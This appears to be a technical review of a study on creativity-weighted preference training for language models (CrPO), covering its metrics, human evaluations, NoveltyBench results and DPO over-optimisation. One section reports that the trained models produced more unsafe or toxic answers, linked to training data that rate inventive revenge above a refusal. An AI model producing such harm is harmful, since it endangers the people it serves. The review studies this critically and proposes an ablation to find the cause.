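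Much of the improvement over the original Llama came from training on the human answers rather than from the scores. Plain DPO produced roughly four fifths of the novelty model's gain in novelty and 60–75% of the diversity model's gain in diversity, but at most a quarter of the surprise model's gain in surprise.

Plain DPO also beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all leading models in early 2025, on the study's creativity measures. Ismayilzada and colleagues take this as evidence that the dataset is strong. It also means that a CrPO model's lead over GPT-4o is weak evidence that the CrPO loss itself increases creativity.

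Adding the quality score raised quality and weakened the targeted property. Between the last two rows of the table, for example, quality rises by 4.3 points while diversity and surprise fall. Some of the weakening is dilution, which occurs whenever CrPO adds another score. If the scores have equal averages and the effect of surprise shrinks in proportion to its share of the total weight, a three-score model should keep a third of the surprise model's gain over plain DPO, and a four-score model should keep a quarter. If plain DPO's surprise score is 80, the two models kept 27% and 11% of that gain. The four-score model's share stays below a quarter for any baseline between 70 and 90, so surprise and quality may also conflict. Replacing the quality scores with random numbers would test this, because random scores would dilute the weights without favouring better answers.

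This test measures quality with a reward model that the researchers trained on the MuCE preference pairs, in which the winner is the answer that people rated more creative. The reward model therefore predicts human creativity ratings, although the paper presents its output as a measure of quality that can trade off against creativity.

A second test, which asked for unusual uses of 25 new objects, shows why this matters:

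| Model | Novelty | Diversity | Surprise | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.18 | 43 | 32.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to brainstorm and select | 0.05 | 0.28 | 14 | 22.0 |
| CrPO, novelty | 0.10 | 0.43 | 144 | 27.5 |
| CrPO, diversity | 0.10 | 0.49 | 204 | 28.9 |
| CrPO, surprise | 0.10 | 0.49 | 591 | 17.9 |
| CrPO, all except quality | 0.10 | 0.47 | 249 | 27.1 |
| CrPO, all four | 0.10 | 0.44 | 203 | 28.6 |

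GPT-4o scores lowest on novelty and diversity but highest on quality, so the reward model, which was trained on human creativity judgments, predicts that people would find its answers the most creative. That prediction may be wrong, because the reward model learned from human writing and might overrate GPT-4o's polished sentences. But the result conflicts with the other three measures, so the four can't all be good predictors of human creativity judgments.

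The targeting is also less precise here, since all the CrPO models tie on novelty to two decimal places and the surprise model ties with the diversity model on diversity. The surprise model's quality is little more than half GPT-4o's, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that CrPO has minimal impact on quality.

Min-p sampling, a decoding method meant to make output more creative without training, raised the original Llama's novelty only from 0.05 to 0.06 and its diversity only from 0.21 to 0.22.

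Ismayilzada and colleagues did not compare CrPO with DivPO, which selects pairs by diversity. They reason that their diversity-only model should beat DivPO because it is equivalent to DDPO, which did. This inference is weak because the Reddit data put DivPO at a disadvantage and MuCE has many more answers per prompt.

### Sample outputs

The paper prints one answer per model to the prompt "At a sleepover we ...". Some of them are shortened here:

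| Writer | Answer |
|---|---|
| A person | "played hide-and-seek by forming into different objects" |
| GPT-4o | "transformed the living room into a magical fort of pillows and fairy lights" |
| Plain DPO | "conducted an experiment to see if a person's personality is changed" |
| CrPO, novelty | "discovered we could all hear each other's thoughts" |
| CrPO, diversity | "construct a space shuttle that takes us to the moon" |
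| CrPO, surprise | "Operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland" |
| CrPO, quality | "began to master the art of telekinesis" |
| CrPO, all except quality | "Built a rollercoaster out of air mattresses" |
| CrPO, all four | "Created an experiment to see if our dreams could be manipulated" |

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all described a fort made from pillows or blankets, a small example of the sameness that CrPO is meant to reduce. The trained models avoid forts, but their answers may share a different theme. Of the ten answers, one from plain DPO and nine from CrPO models, three describe an experiment and a fourth describes an underwater laboratory. This probably comes from the training data, since 40% of the pairs ask for research questions, hypotheses or experiments. One answer per model can't establish a pattern, but anyone using MuCE should check whether its scientific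 tasks affect other kinds of writing.

Two of the answers also don't fit the sentence they are supposed to finish. "At a sleepover we construct a space shuttle" is in the wrong tense for a story about the past, and the surprise model's answer reads like an instruction.

### Varying the injection weights

Ismayilzada and colleagues also varied the injection weights from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and averaged three training runs for each setting. For most scores, a weight of 0.5 gave the largest gain, and higher weights added little or caused a slight loss. Quality peaked at a weight of 1.

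A novelty weight of 0.5 works nearly as well as a weight of 2. If the researchers varied one weight and left the others at zero, the CrPO loss suggests a simpler explanation than diminishing returns. The paper doesn't say outright that they did this, but each plot varies a single weight, and the text describes the models as optimised for one dimension. The surprise results also suggest they did. The plot for the surprise weight extends to about 250, close to the 231 of the surprise-only model, while the models that combined surprise with at least two other scores reached only 97 and 120.

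With a single score, a positive $\lambda$ only rescales the whole loss, which has little effect under Adam. TRL, the study's training library, uses a version of Adam by default. For two winners with scaled novelty scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the next table compares the printed loss with an alternative that weights each pair by $1 + \lambda_n \times \text{novelty}$.

| $\lambda_n$ | Pair weights in CrPO | Ratio | Pair weights with the added 1 | Ratio |
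|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | undefined | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 4 | 1.1 and 1.4 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 4 | 1.2 and 1.8 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.4 and 1.6 | 4 | 1.4 and 2.6 | 1.86 |

Under the printed loss, the models with weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 all train with the same relative emphasis on novel winners. We would therefore expect a nearly flat curve, and it doesn't show that the benefit of novelty runs out. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 is not a small change, because it replaces equal pair weights with fully unequal ones.

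The first row has another problem. If every injection weight is 0, the printed loss is zero for every pair, so training would leave the fine-tuned model unchanged. The baseline in the plots must therefore be plain DPO. In the preprint, Ismayilzada and colleagues call it "the model without any injection" and report that every positive weight consistently outperformed it. The baseline's quality also lies within the plots' range of roughly 26 to 34, whereas the fine-tuned model without preference training had the worst quality in the main test.

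The researchers may have switched to the ordinary DPO loss for this baseline, or their code may add 1 to the weights, which would make plain DPO the natural starting point. In the second case, λ would actually control the strength of steering, and the flat curve would need another explanation. The flat curve therefore favours the printed loss, but the published code should settle the question.

Gradient clipping, which happens more often when all the pair weights are larger, could explain the slight decline at high weights. The decline and the quality peak at 1 could also be due to chance, since each plotted value averages only three training runs. The quality plot spans only about one point and uses a different scale from the paper's other quality results, so it is hard to tell whether the peak matters in practice.

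Changing one weight also affected the other properties. Raising the novelty, diversity or surprise weight lowered quality, though not significantly. Novelty and diversity tended to rise together. More weight on novelty generally increased surprise, but more weight on surprise reduced novelty. Ismayilzada and colleagues found no clear relationship between surprise and diversity, but their tables suggest one. In the main test, the surprise model scored 0.44 on diversity, compared with 0.36–0.40 for plain DPO, and the diversity model scored 116 on surprise, compared with 70–90 for plain DPO.

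To find out how strongly to apply a score, a developer would have to change the ratios between pair weights, for example by adding a constant to each weight or raising the weights to a power. Changing the relative injection weights of several scores would also change these ratios, but the study kept the injection weights equal in every combined model.

### Human judgments of creativity

Fifteen people recruited online compared answers from five CrPO models with answers from four other models, without knowing that AI had written them. All the answers were sentence endings for four prompts. The judges chose the more creative answer in each pair, and the majority's choice won. The table gives the CrPO models' win rates.

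| CrPO model | Against plain DPO | Against GPT-4o | Against Llama Instruct | Against fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| Diversity | 68.8% | 37.5% | 18.8% | 100% |
| Surprise | 43.8% | 56.2% | 43.8% | 93.8% |
| All except quality | 56.2% | 56.2% | 68.8% | 100% |
| All four | 50.0% | 43.8% | 56.2% | 93.8% |
| Average | 51% | 46% | 45% | 93% |

The averages in the last row are not in the paper. They show that CrPO models overall did no better than plain DPO and slightly worse than GPT-4o and the original Llama. Only the model with all scores except quality beat every competitor.

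The 320 comparisons divide into 20 match-ups of 16, so a win rate of 56.2% means nine wins and seven losses. In a sign test on each match-up, only five differences are significant at the 5% level. Four are wins over the model with fine-tuning only, and the fifth is the diversity model's 3 to 13 loss to the original Llama. Even the best CrPO model's 29 wins in 48 comparisons with plain DPO, GPT-4o and Llama have a p-value of about 0.2. That model was also the best of five, which makes a lucky result more likely.

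Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that their models outperform strong baselines, including GPT-4o, in both automated and human evaluations. The human results support the narrower claim that preference training improves greatly on fine-tuning alone, but not the claim that CrPO models in general outperform these baselines.

The judges also saw selected answers rather than typical ones. To compare the models at their best, the researchers kept the four of each model's 16 answers per prompt with the highest sum of automatic novelty, diversity, surprise and quality scores. But CrPO had trained its models on winners with high values of those same scores. A model with erratic output may also gain more from this selection than a consistent one, because its failures are less likely to reach the judges. The selection could also put a model at a disadvantage if the scores favoured strange answers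 over good ones. A random sample would have avoided these problems.

The judges agreed moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46) and, unlike the DDPO judges, were not among the study's authors. The main weakness is the small number of comparisons.

### NoveltyBench

Ismayilzada and colleagues used the curated set of 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. The prompts ask for random choices, facts with many correct answers, creative writing and opinions. Examples include rolling an imaginary 20-sided die and naming a capital city in Africa. Each model answers every prompt ten times.

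A classifier then groups answers that are effectively the same. People labelled 1,000 pairs of answers to train it, counting two answers as different if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Novelty is the number of groups among the ten answers. NoveltyBench doesn't use embedding distances or perplexity, so it is a more independent test of CrPO than the main test.

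Quality on NoveltyBench depends partly on novelty. The benchmark imagines a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability $p = 0.8$. With $u_i$ as the usefulness of answer $i$, the quality of $k$ answers is

$$\frac{1 - p}{1 - p^k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1} \, n_i \, u_i$$

where $n_i$ is 1 if the answer belongs to a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Ten different answers with a usefulness of 4 therefore give a quality of 4. Ten copies of an answer with a usefulness of 8 give only 1.8, since the nine repeats count for nothing.

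CrPO models set a new record for novelty on the benchmark's leaderboard, but the model with fine-tuning only had the highest quality. It beat the existing language models by a large margin and the CrPO models by a smaller one. The quality formula rewards variety, and the CrPO models gave more distinct answers, so their individual answers must have been less useful on average, at least early in the sequence.

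In the main test, the same fine-tuned model scored lowest on quality. The two tests use different prompts and reward models, so both results could be correct, but the reversal shows that a single quality score is weak evidence.

The Skywork reward model produced both the usefulness scores and the quality scores used in CrPO training. The CrPO models trained with the quality score were therefore graded by the same model that had scored their training data. This overlap should have favoured them, but they still scored below a model trained without those quality scores.

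Ismayilzada and colleagues discuss how the CrPO models compare with fine-tuning and existing models on NoveltyBench, but not with plain DPO. Without that comparison, the novelty record can't be credited to the creativity scores, because human answers and ordinary preference training could account for much of it.

### When training and testing share a metric

The main test scores novelty, diversity and surprise with the same formulas that supplied the training weights. The surprise model learned most strongly from human answers to which Gemma assigned low probability, and the test confirms that the model writes text to which Gemma also assigns low probability. This shows that the weights steer the model, but not that readers find the text more surprising.

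Reusing a metric is reasonable as a first check. If the surprise model had not raised Gemma's perplexity, the method would have failed at its own objective. But the size of the increase can't be taken as a measure of creativity. Scoring the outputs with a different embedding model and a different language model would show whether the gains depend on the models used for scoring. Revealing a flaw in a formula itself, such as the absolute value in the novelty score, would also require human ratings of each property, but the human test asked only about overall creativity.

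The quality measure in the main test overlaps with training through its labels rather than through a formula. Plain DPO, CrPO and the reward model that grades their outputs all learn from the MuCE pairs. If the human raters favoured elaborate answers, for instance, the trained models could learn that bias and the reward model would give them higher scores for it.

The story experiments by Sahu and colleagues, a partial outside check on CrPO, confirmed its gain in diversity, but the stories became less relevant to their prompts. None of CrPO's four scores directly measures relevance, although the reward model may take it into account.

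### Comparison with brain activity

*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) later compared the internal workings of the four-score CrPO model with brain scans of 170 people. The participants thought of creative uses for everyday objects and, as a control, named typical properties of objects.

To look for shared structure, the researchers measured how much each person's brain activity differed between every pair of objects, such as a kite and a rope. They did the same for the activity inside a language model given the same instructions. If the pairs that differ most in the brain also tend to differ most in the model, the two are aligned. Here "aligned" means only that they are similar, and has nothing to do with whether the model is safe.

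Models with more original ideas aligned more closely with two brain networks associated with creativity. The relationship was clearest before the models began to answer. To study the effect of training, the researchers split the human responses by their creativity ratings. The CrPO model remained aligned with brain activity during highly creative responses but, unlike other versions of Llama, was not positively aligned with activity during less creative ones. A version trained on a reasoning model's output showed the opposite pattern, aligning negatively with activity during highly creative responses.

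This suggests that creativity training may alter how a model represents a task as well as which words it prefers. Ismayilzada and colleagues included the fine-tuned and plain DPO versions of Llama, as the earlier human test did, to help separate the effect of the CrPO loss from that of the data. The evidence is still indirect. It concerns one CrPO model trained with all four scores, so it can't show which score matters. The researchers repeated the training comparison with Qwen models, but none of those was trained for creativity. CrPO's training tasks also included thinking of unusual uses for objects. Creativity still has to be judged from the answers themselves, because a brain-like pattern of activity doesn't make them more creative.

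### Unsafe output after creativity training

Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that CrPO models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic answers, even when the prompt did not ask for them. This observation was informal, and they did not count the unsafe answers or measure the difference from plain DPO. They warn against using the models in safety-critical applications.

The training data are a likely cause. Psychologists study malevolent creativity by asking people how they would take revenge on or sabotage a wrongdoer, and MuCE includes 16,536 such answers. In one scenario, a student wants to submit ideas stolen from a classmate's notebook. The dataset's example of a low-rated answer is a refusal, "I will not do the above", while its high-rated example proposes ruining the notebook with water at the last moment.

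These ratings make sense as a measure of creativity, but when used to train a language model, they reward more inventive ways of causing harm and can penalise a refusal. The filter that removed answers rated below 20 may have excluded this particular refusal, but the 424 malevolent pairs still train the model to prefer the more creative revenge. The fine-tuning data contain another 82 highly rated malevolent answers.

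These pairs may not be the main cause, since they make up only 1% of the preference data, though they cover 21 of its 142 prompts. Plain DPO used the same pairs, so they alone can't explain any difference between it and CrPO. The surprise score could add to the problem. Gemma was trained to avoid harmful text, so it may assign an especially low probability to a harmful winner, which would then get a large weight. The surprise model's sleepover answer, in which the guests perform surgery on one another, hints at how favouring unexpected text can lead to harmful text. The additional training might also have weakened the safety behaviour that Llama and Mistral had already learned, whatever the new data contained.

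Separating these explanations would take a fairly small experiment:

| Training | With malevolent answers | Without malevolent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | Effect of the full dataset | Effect of preference training on harmless creativity |
| CrPO, surprise only | Effect of the full dataset and surprise weights | Effect of surprise weights on harmless creativity |
| CrPO, all four | Effect of the full dataset and combined weights | Effect of combined weights on harmless creativity |

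For the right-hand column, the malevolent answers would have to be removed from both the fine-tuning and the preference data. Each model would then answer the same ordinary and harmful prompts, with the original Llama and the fine-tuned model as baselines. If removing the malevolent answers restored safe behaviour in every row, the data would be the cause of the unsafe behaviour. The weights would be the cause if plain DPO stayed safe while CrPO did not.

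## Over-optimisation of the scores and of the DPO loss

A score-weighted model can get worse during training for two reasons. It can learn the errors in a score along with the property the score is meant to measure. It can also over-optimise the DPO loss, which happens in plain DPO too. A better score fixes only the first problem, and stopping training sooner mainly limits the second, so a developer needs to know which one has occurred.

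### Learning the errors in a score

Suppose an originality score $s$ equals a text's true originality $t$ plus random noise $e$, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. A text with a high score probably has both above-average originality and a lucky error. If the noise averages zero and $\mu$ is the average originality, the expected originality is

$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(s - \mu)$$

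where $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of originality and noise. If these are equal, the fraction is one half. A text that scores 2 above average is then expected to be only 1 above average in originality, and the rest is error. With noise four times as variable as originality, the expected originality falls to 0.4 above average.

Weighting by the score therefore favours texts with positive errors. If originality and error both have variance 1, pair weights of $e^{s/2}$ raise the weighted average score of the winners by 1, of which 0.5 is originality and 0.5 is error. When the variances are equal, any weights that depend only on the score give the same even split. The heavily weighted texts are still more original than the others, so this kind of noise weakens the steering but doesn't reverse it.

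The steering can reverse if the worst scoring errors occur at the highest scores. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 winners follow the pattern above, and the other 10 are garbled texts that score 5 above average for originality but are actually 2 below average.

| Score above average (within 0.5) | Ordinary texts | Garbled texts | Average originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 105 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 32 | 0 | 1.4 |
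| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | about 1 | 10 | −1.7 |

Moderate weights would improve this training set, but weights concentrated on the highest scores would mostly teach the model to write garbled text. CrPO's human filter should keep most of these texts from being chosen as preferred responses, but a developer without human ratings can't use that filter.

DDPO and CrPO set their scores before training, so they never reward new text that a formula scores too highly, as online reinforcement learning can. But a model can still exaggerate an error already in the data, as plain DPO does with length.

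### KL divergence and the over-optimisation curve

Researchers usually measure how far training has moved a model by the same KL divergence that RLHF penalises:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is often called the reverse KL. The forward KL swaps the two models, so it averages over text from the reference model instead of the trained one. The table assumes a prompt with only two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often.

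| Trained model's probabilities | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.69 | infinite |

The reverse KL barely changes as the second answer disappears. It also adds up over tokens, so a shift of 0.02 at each token of a 200-token story totals 4, while losing one of two equally likely plots would add at most 0.69. A low reverse KL therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its variety.

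Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that in RLHF, true quality rises and then falls as the language model moves away from the reference model, even though the reward model's score keeps rising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether this also happens without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They compared DPO with IPO, which fits the gap to a fixed target, and SLiC, whose loss becomes zero once the gap is large enough. They ran each method for one epoch at each of seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts.

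For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With looser settings, the models usually performed best after only a quarter of the epoch, or about 180 updates of 128 pairs each. A CrPO run takes up to 660 updates. The researchers tested only a few checkpoints per run, so the peak could be earlier or later.

The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately and reached much higher KL values under the same settings. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable and showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. A smaller test with Gemma-2-2B on dialogue gave similar curves for DPO and SLiC. These models are small and old by current standards, so the 25% figure justifies checking early checkpoints but does not set a stopping point.

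The 2024 study fitted the win rates with the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL at the peak. Its fitting error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a curve that rises and then falls, but not this particular formula.

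Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit rewards' ranking accuracy was a useful guide to quality. A developer who watches only these two numbers could miss the peak in quality.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by noting that the DPO loss does not determine how much probability goes to responses outside the data. Suppose response A beats response B once, B beats A once, and a third response, C, never appears in the data. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is the same whether the trained model gives A, B and C probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, or 1%, 1% and 98%. In a toy version of text generation with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, though the DPO results varied a lot between runs.

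### How the winner can lose probability

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, examine a winner with a reference probability of 0.4 and a loser with 0.1. The table shows the DPO loss for this pair at β = 0.1.

| Change in training | Winner | Loser | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Winner doubles | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.659 |
| Loser falls to a hundredth | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.599 | 0.489 |
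| Winner halves, loser falls to a thousandth | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.7999 | 0.430 |

The last row has the lowest loss, even though the winner is half as likely as before. The winner's probability can grow by a factor of at most 2.5 here, while the loser's can shrink without limit. Most of the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has judged.

This explains why the loss allows the winner's probability to fall, but not why training makes it fall. If every response had its own adjustable parameter, a small DPO step on one pair would raise the winner's parameter and lower the loser's by the same amount, so the winner's probability would always rise. In a language model, the two responses share parameters, so an update that makes the loser less likely can also make a similar winner less likely.

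Some decline in the winners' log-probability is also expected after supervised fine-tuning. If the reference model already matches the distribution of winning responses, the average change in their log-probability relative to that model equals minus the forward KL, so it can't be positive. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this decline in the 2024 study and found another hump-shaped curve, with better summaries at a moderate decline and worse ones at a larger decline.

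Cho and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of a preference dataset to make the dynamics easy to see. Winners and losers both became less likely under DPO, and so did the two combined. Repeating a small dataset 100 times is much more extreme than DDPO's three epochs or CrPO's one.

Bounded DPO replaces the loser's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. With an equal mixture, reducing the loser's probability to zero can widen the gap by at most β log 2. In the example above, raising the winner's probability to 1 adds β log 2.5, so the winner now affects the gap more than the loser does. Bounded DPO raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, from 25.25 to 27.15 for the 500-million-parameter model and from 72.73 to 74.28 for a 7-billion-parameter one. These gains are modest and come from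 one run per setting.

Adding a supervised loss on the winners also keeps their probabilities from falling, but this loss can easily outweigh the DPO loss. With β = 0.1 and a common weight of 1 on the supervised loss, it pushes the winner's probability up at least ten times as hard as the DPO loss. In the 100-epoch experiment, it drove the winners' probabilities towards 100%. Memorising the winners would be a poor result for a method meant to increase variety.

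### Likelihood, quality and diversity

A high winner probability isn't a reliable sign of quality either. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's. They tried six settings for each method on two datasets, one with 62,600 training pairs. A reward model then compared the outputs with those of other chat models on 433 prompts.

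Quality was often best when the winners' likelihood was neither very high nor very low. Models that assigned more probability to the winners recalled facts better but repeated more phrases across prompts. Slightly lower likelihood made the output more diverse and tended to improve quality, up to a point. For DPO and IPO, very wide likelihood gaps between winners and losers could reduce quality after about 1,000 updates, or roughly half an epoch on the 62,600 pairs.

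Shi and colleagues identified two warning signs in next-token probabilities. One is a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely tokens, a measure of how evenly probability is spread among them. The table shows how this can happen, using three tokens instead of ten.

| Stage | Winner's token | Alternative A | Alternative B | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
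| Useful variety | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| Over-optimised | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

Entropy first rises because the probabilities of alternative tokens approach that of the preferred response's token. It falls once training has made that token so unlikely that another dominates. For DPO and IPO, quality often peaked when entropy began to fall.

The other sign, which appeared mainly with the hinge loss, is a fall in the combined probability of the top ten tokens. The model then picks unlikely tokens more often, which can produce random text or sudden switches between languages.

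Diversity between prompts kept rising after quality had begun to fall, because the measure counts distinct word sequences whether or not they make sense. A developer who tracked only diversity during a DDPO run could therefore think the model was improving when it was getting worse.

### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers still treat over-optimisation as a problem for DPO but disagree that missing data is the whole cause. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, cite earlier experiments in which data coverage and quality couldn't convincingly explain why DPO-like methods deteriorate more than online ones. They attribute the problem to how DPO keeps the model close to the reference model. Its loss acts like a KL penalty only while the two models are close, because it measures change on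 a fixed set of responses and misses probability that moves to other responses.

Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight, which estimates how often the current model would produce the pair:

$$w = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},\; \epsilon\right)$$

The constant $\epsilon$ caps the weight, because a few huge ratios could otherwise destabilise training. The paper prints "max" instead of "min", which would set a lower bound on the weight, but the text clearly describes an upper bound.

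If the winner's log-probability rises by 1 and the loser's falls by 1, the weight stays at 1. If the winner's rises by 2 and the loser's falls by 6, the weight drops to 0.018. If the winner's falls by 3 and the loser's by 11, the weight is less than one millionth. A pair therefore almost stops affecting training once the current model has become unlikely to produce it, much like early stopping for individual pairs.

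In a calculation with four possible responses, Nguyen and colleagues compared the direction of DPO's regularising gradient with that of a true KL penalty. The two agreed when β was large but could point in opposite directions when it was small. With importance weights, they agreed closely for all β from 0.05 to 1. The paper also reports that the weights reduced over-optimisation in language models, especially when regularisation was weak, and gave better results than other remedies.

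An alternative is to adjust β for each pair during training, as Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) do in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. They lower β for a pair if they estimate that a slightly smaller value would separate the winner from the loser more clearly, and raise it if a larger value would. The estimate reuses outputs that DPO already computes, so it needs no extra runs of the model.

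With Llama-3-8B, this method, ε-DPO, had a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 43.4% for β-DPO, which adjusts β by batch. TR-DPO, which replaces the reference model with newer versions during training, had 42.8% or 43.5%, depending on the variant. The baseline figures come from earlier papers, so small differences mean little. Lee and colleagues also compared quality at different KL values on a dialogue dataset. ε-DPO's best result was better than DPO's, while TR-DPO needed a higher KL to reach similar quality.

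ε-DPO tends to raise β for pairs with small or uncertain gaps, while β-DPO raises it for pairs with large ones. Both beat DPO, so their success doesn't settle which pairs need the tighter hold.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several small add-ons to the same model, each on a separate part of the data. When they generate text, they give each response roughly the lowest probability that any of the resulting models assigns to it. For example, a garbled answer with probabilities of 0.20, 0.01 and 0.01 under three models gets about 0.01, while a good answer with 0.10, 0.12 and 0.09 gets about 0.09. They report consistent improvements over DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and good results at 34 billion. Their proof covers only a simplified setting with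 a finite list of prompts and responses.

This approach could counteract creativity scores, because it favours answers that are likely under all the models. An original answer learned from only one part of the data would lose probability, just as the garbled one did. The paper doesn't develop the method for creative writing, so a developer would have to measure this effect.

### Do pair weights make it worse?

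Score errors are the strongest argument against pair weights. If the scores are noisy, it follows mathematically that higher weights go disproportionately to texts that were scored too high. Experiments also suggest that the model learns what the weights emphasise, since each CrPO model trained with a single score moved towards that score. It is unclear how much of that movement was due to score errors, because nobody rated the outputs separately for novelty, diversity and surprise.

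For overtraining on the DPO loss, the argument has more steps. Unequal weights make training depend on fewer texts. A standard way to measure this is the effective number of pairs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This equals the actual number of pairs when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one pair has nearly all the weight. The table gives its value for the weights from earlier examples.

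| Pair weights | Effective share of the pairs |
|---|---|
| All equal, as in plain DPO | 100% |
| Sum of four independent, evenly spread scores | 92% |
| One evenly spread score | 75% |
| DDPO weights of 0, 0.6 and 2.4 | 49% |
| Min-max scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 1 | 23% |

If the scores were evenly spread, CrPO's 42,058 weighted pairs would be equivalent to about 31,500 equally weighted pairs when using one score and 38,800 when using all four. The weighting therefore concentrates training only mildly, unless an outlier or a small group of responses makes the weights very unequal. There are even fewer distinct texts, because a winning response in CrPO can appear in up to ten pairs.

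The heavily weighted texts are probably also rarer under the reference model. But neither the surprise score nor deviation measures a text's probability under the model in training, so this is plausible but untested.

The claim that over-optimisation starts earlier with fewer and rarer texts is also an inference. The toy experiment with one pair and the training on 1% of a dataset are consistent with it, but neither varied how concentrated the weights were. The closest evidence is that DDPO's quality dropped when prompts had few responses, but this drop has other possible explanations.

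The effect of a small β is the best-tested part of the argument. In the 2024 study, a small β led to higher KL and an earlier decline. It also amplifies the ratios between pair weights at the optimum, but real runs stop well short of that optimum, so the two effects may combine less strongly than the formula implies.

Weights may also make it harder to choose a stopping point. In the earlier simplified calculation, a pair with four times the weight reaches any gap four times as fast. Training could therefore go too far on unusual winners before the model has learned much from ordinary ones.

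Weights can also distort the final model when it isn't flexible enough to satisfy all the preferences. Language-model experiments by Gopalan and colleagues suggest that limited flexibility matters in practice. They added adjustable terms to the DPO loss to compensate for it and trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% with the extra terms. The experiments didn't test whether score weights make the problem worse.

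No one appears to have directly tested score-weighted DPO for over-optimisation. The DDPO and CrPO results compare finished models. DDPO mostly kept plain DPO's quality, so a large general loss of quality seems unlikely. The importance-sampling results show that pair weights can reduce over-optimisation, but those weights shrink as the model moves away from a pair, while creativity weights stay fixed.

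A direct test would be to train three versions at several values of β: plain DPO, score-weighted DPO, and DPO with the same weights shuffled among the pairs. Judges would then compare checkpoints with similar KL. If quality declined earlier with shuffled weights than with plain DPO, the unequal weighting itself would be responsible. If it declined earlier only with the real weights, the cause would be the texts that the score selects.

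### Safeguards

Raising β limits KL and reduces the amplification of weight ratios, and the 2024 experiments support doing so for plain DPO. But it also weakens the intended steering. In the same experiments, length explained more of a model's implicit reward when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a restricted model relies more on simple features of the data. A larger β could therefore leave a creativity-trained model with the superficial signs of originality, such as odd words, and fewer of the harder ones, though nobody has tested this for creativity scores.

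Early stopping has good support in principle, since quality often peaks before training ends, but it is hard to choose a signal for when to stop. Barla and colleagues warn that validation loss, the DPO loss on held-out pairs, is only loosely related to the quality of generated text. Shi and colleagues propose stopping rules based on entropy and top-token signals, which take little compute to monitor, but they don't establish a threshold. Creative tasks may need a broader spread of tokens than factual ones, so a threshold from one task may fail on another. It is safer to generate text at several checkpoints, starting well before the end of the first epoch, and judge the text itself.

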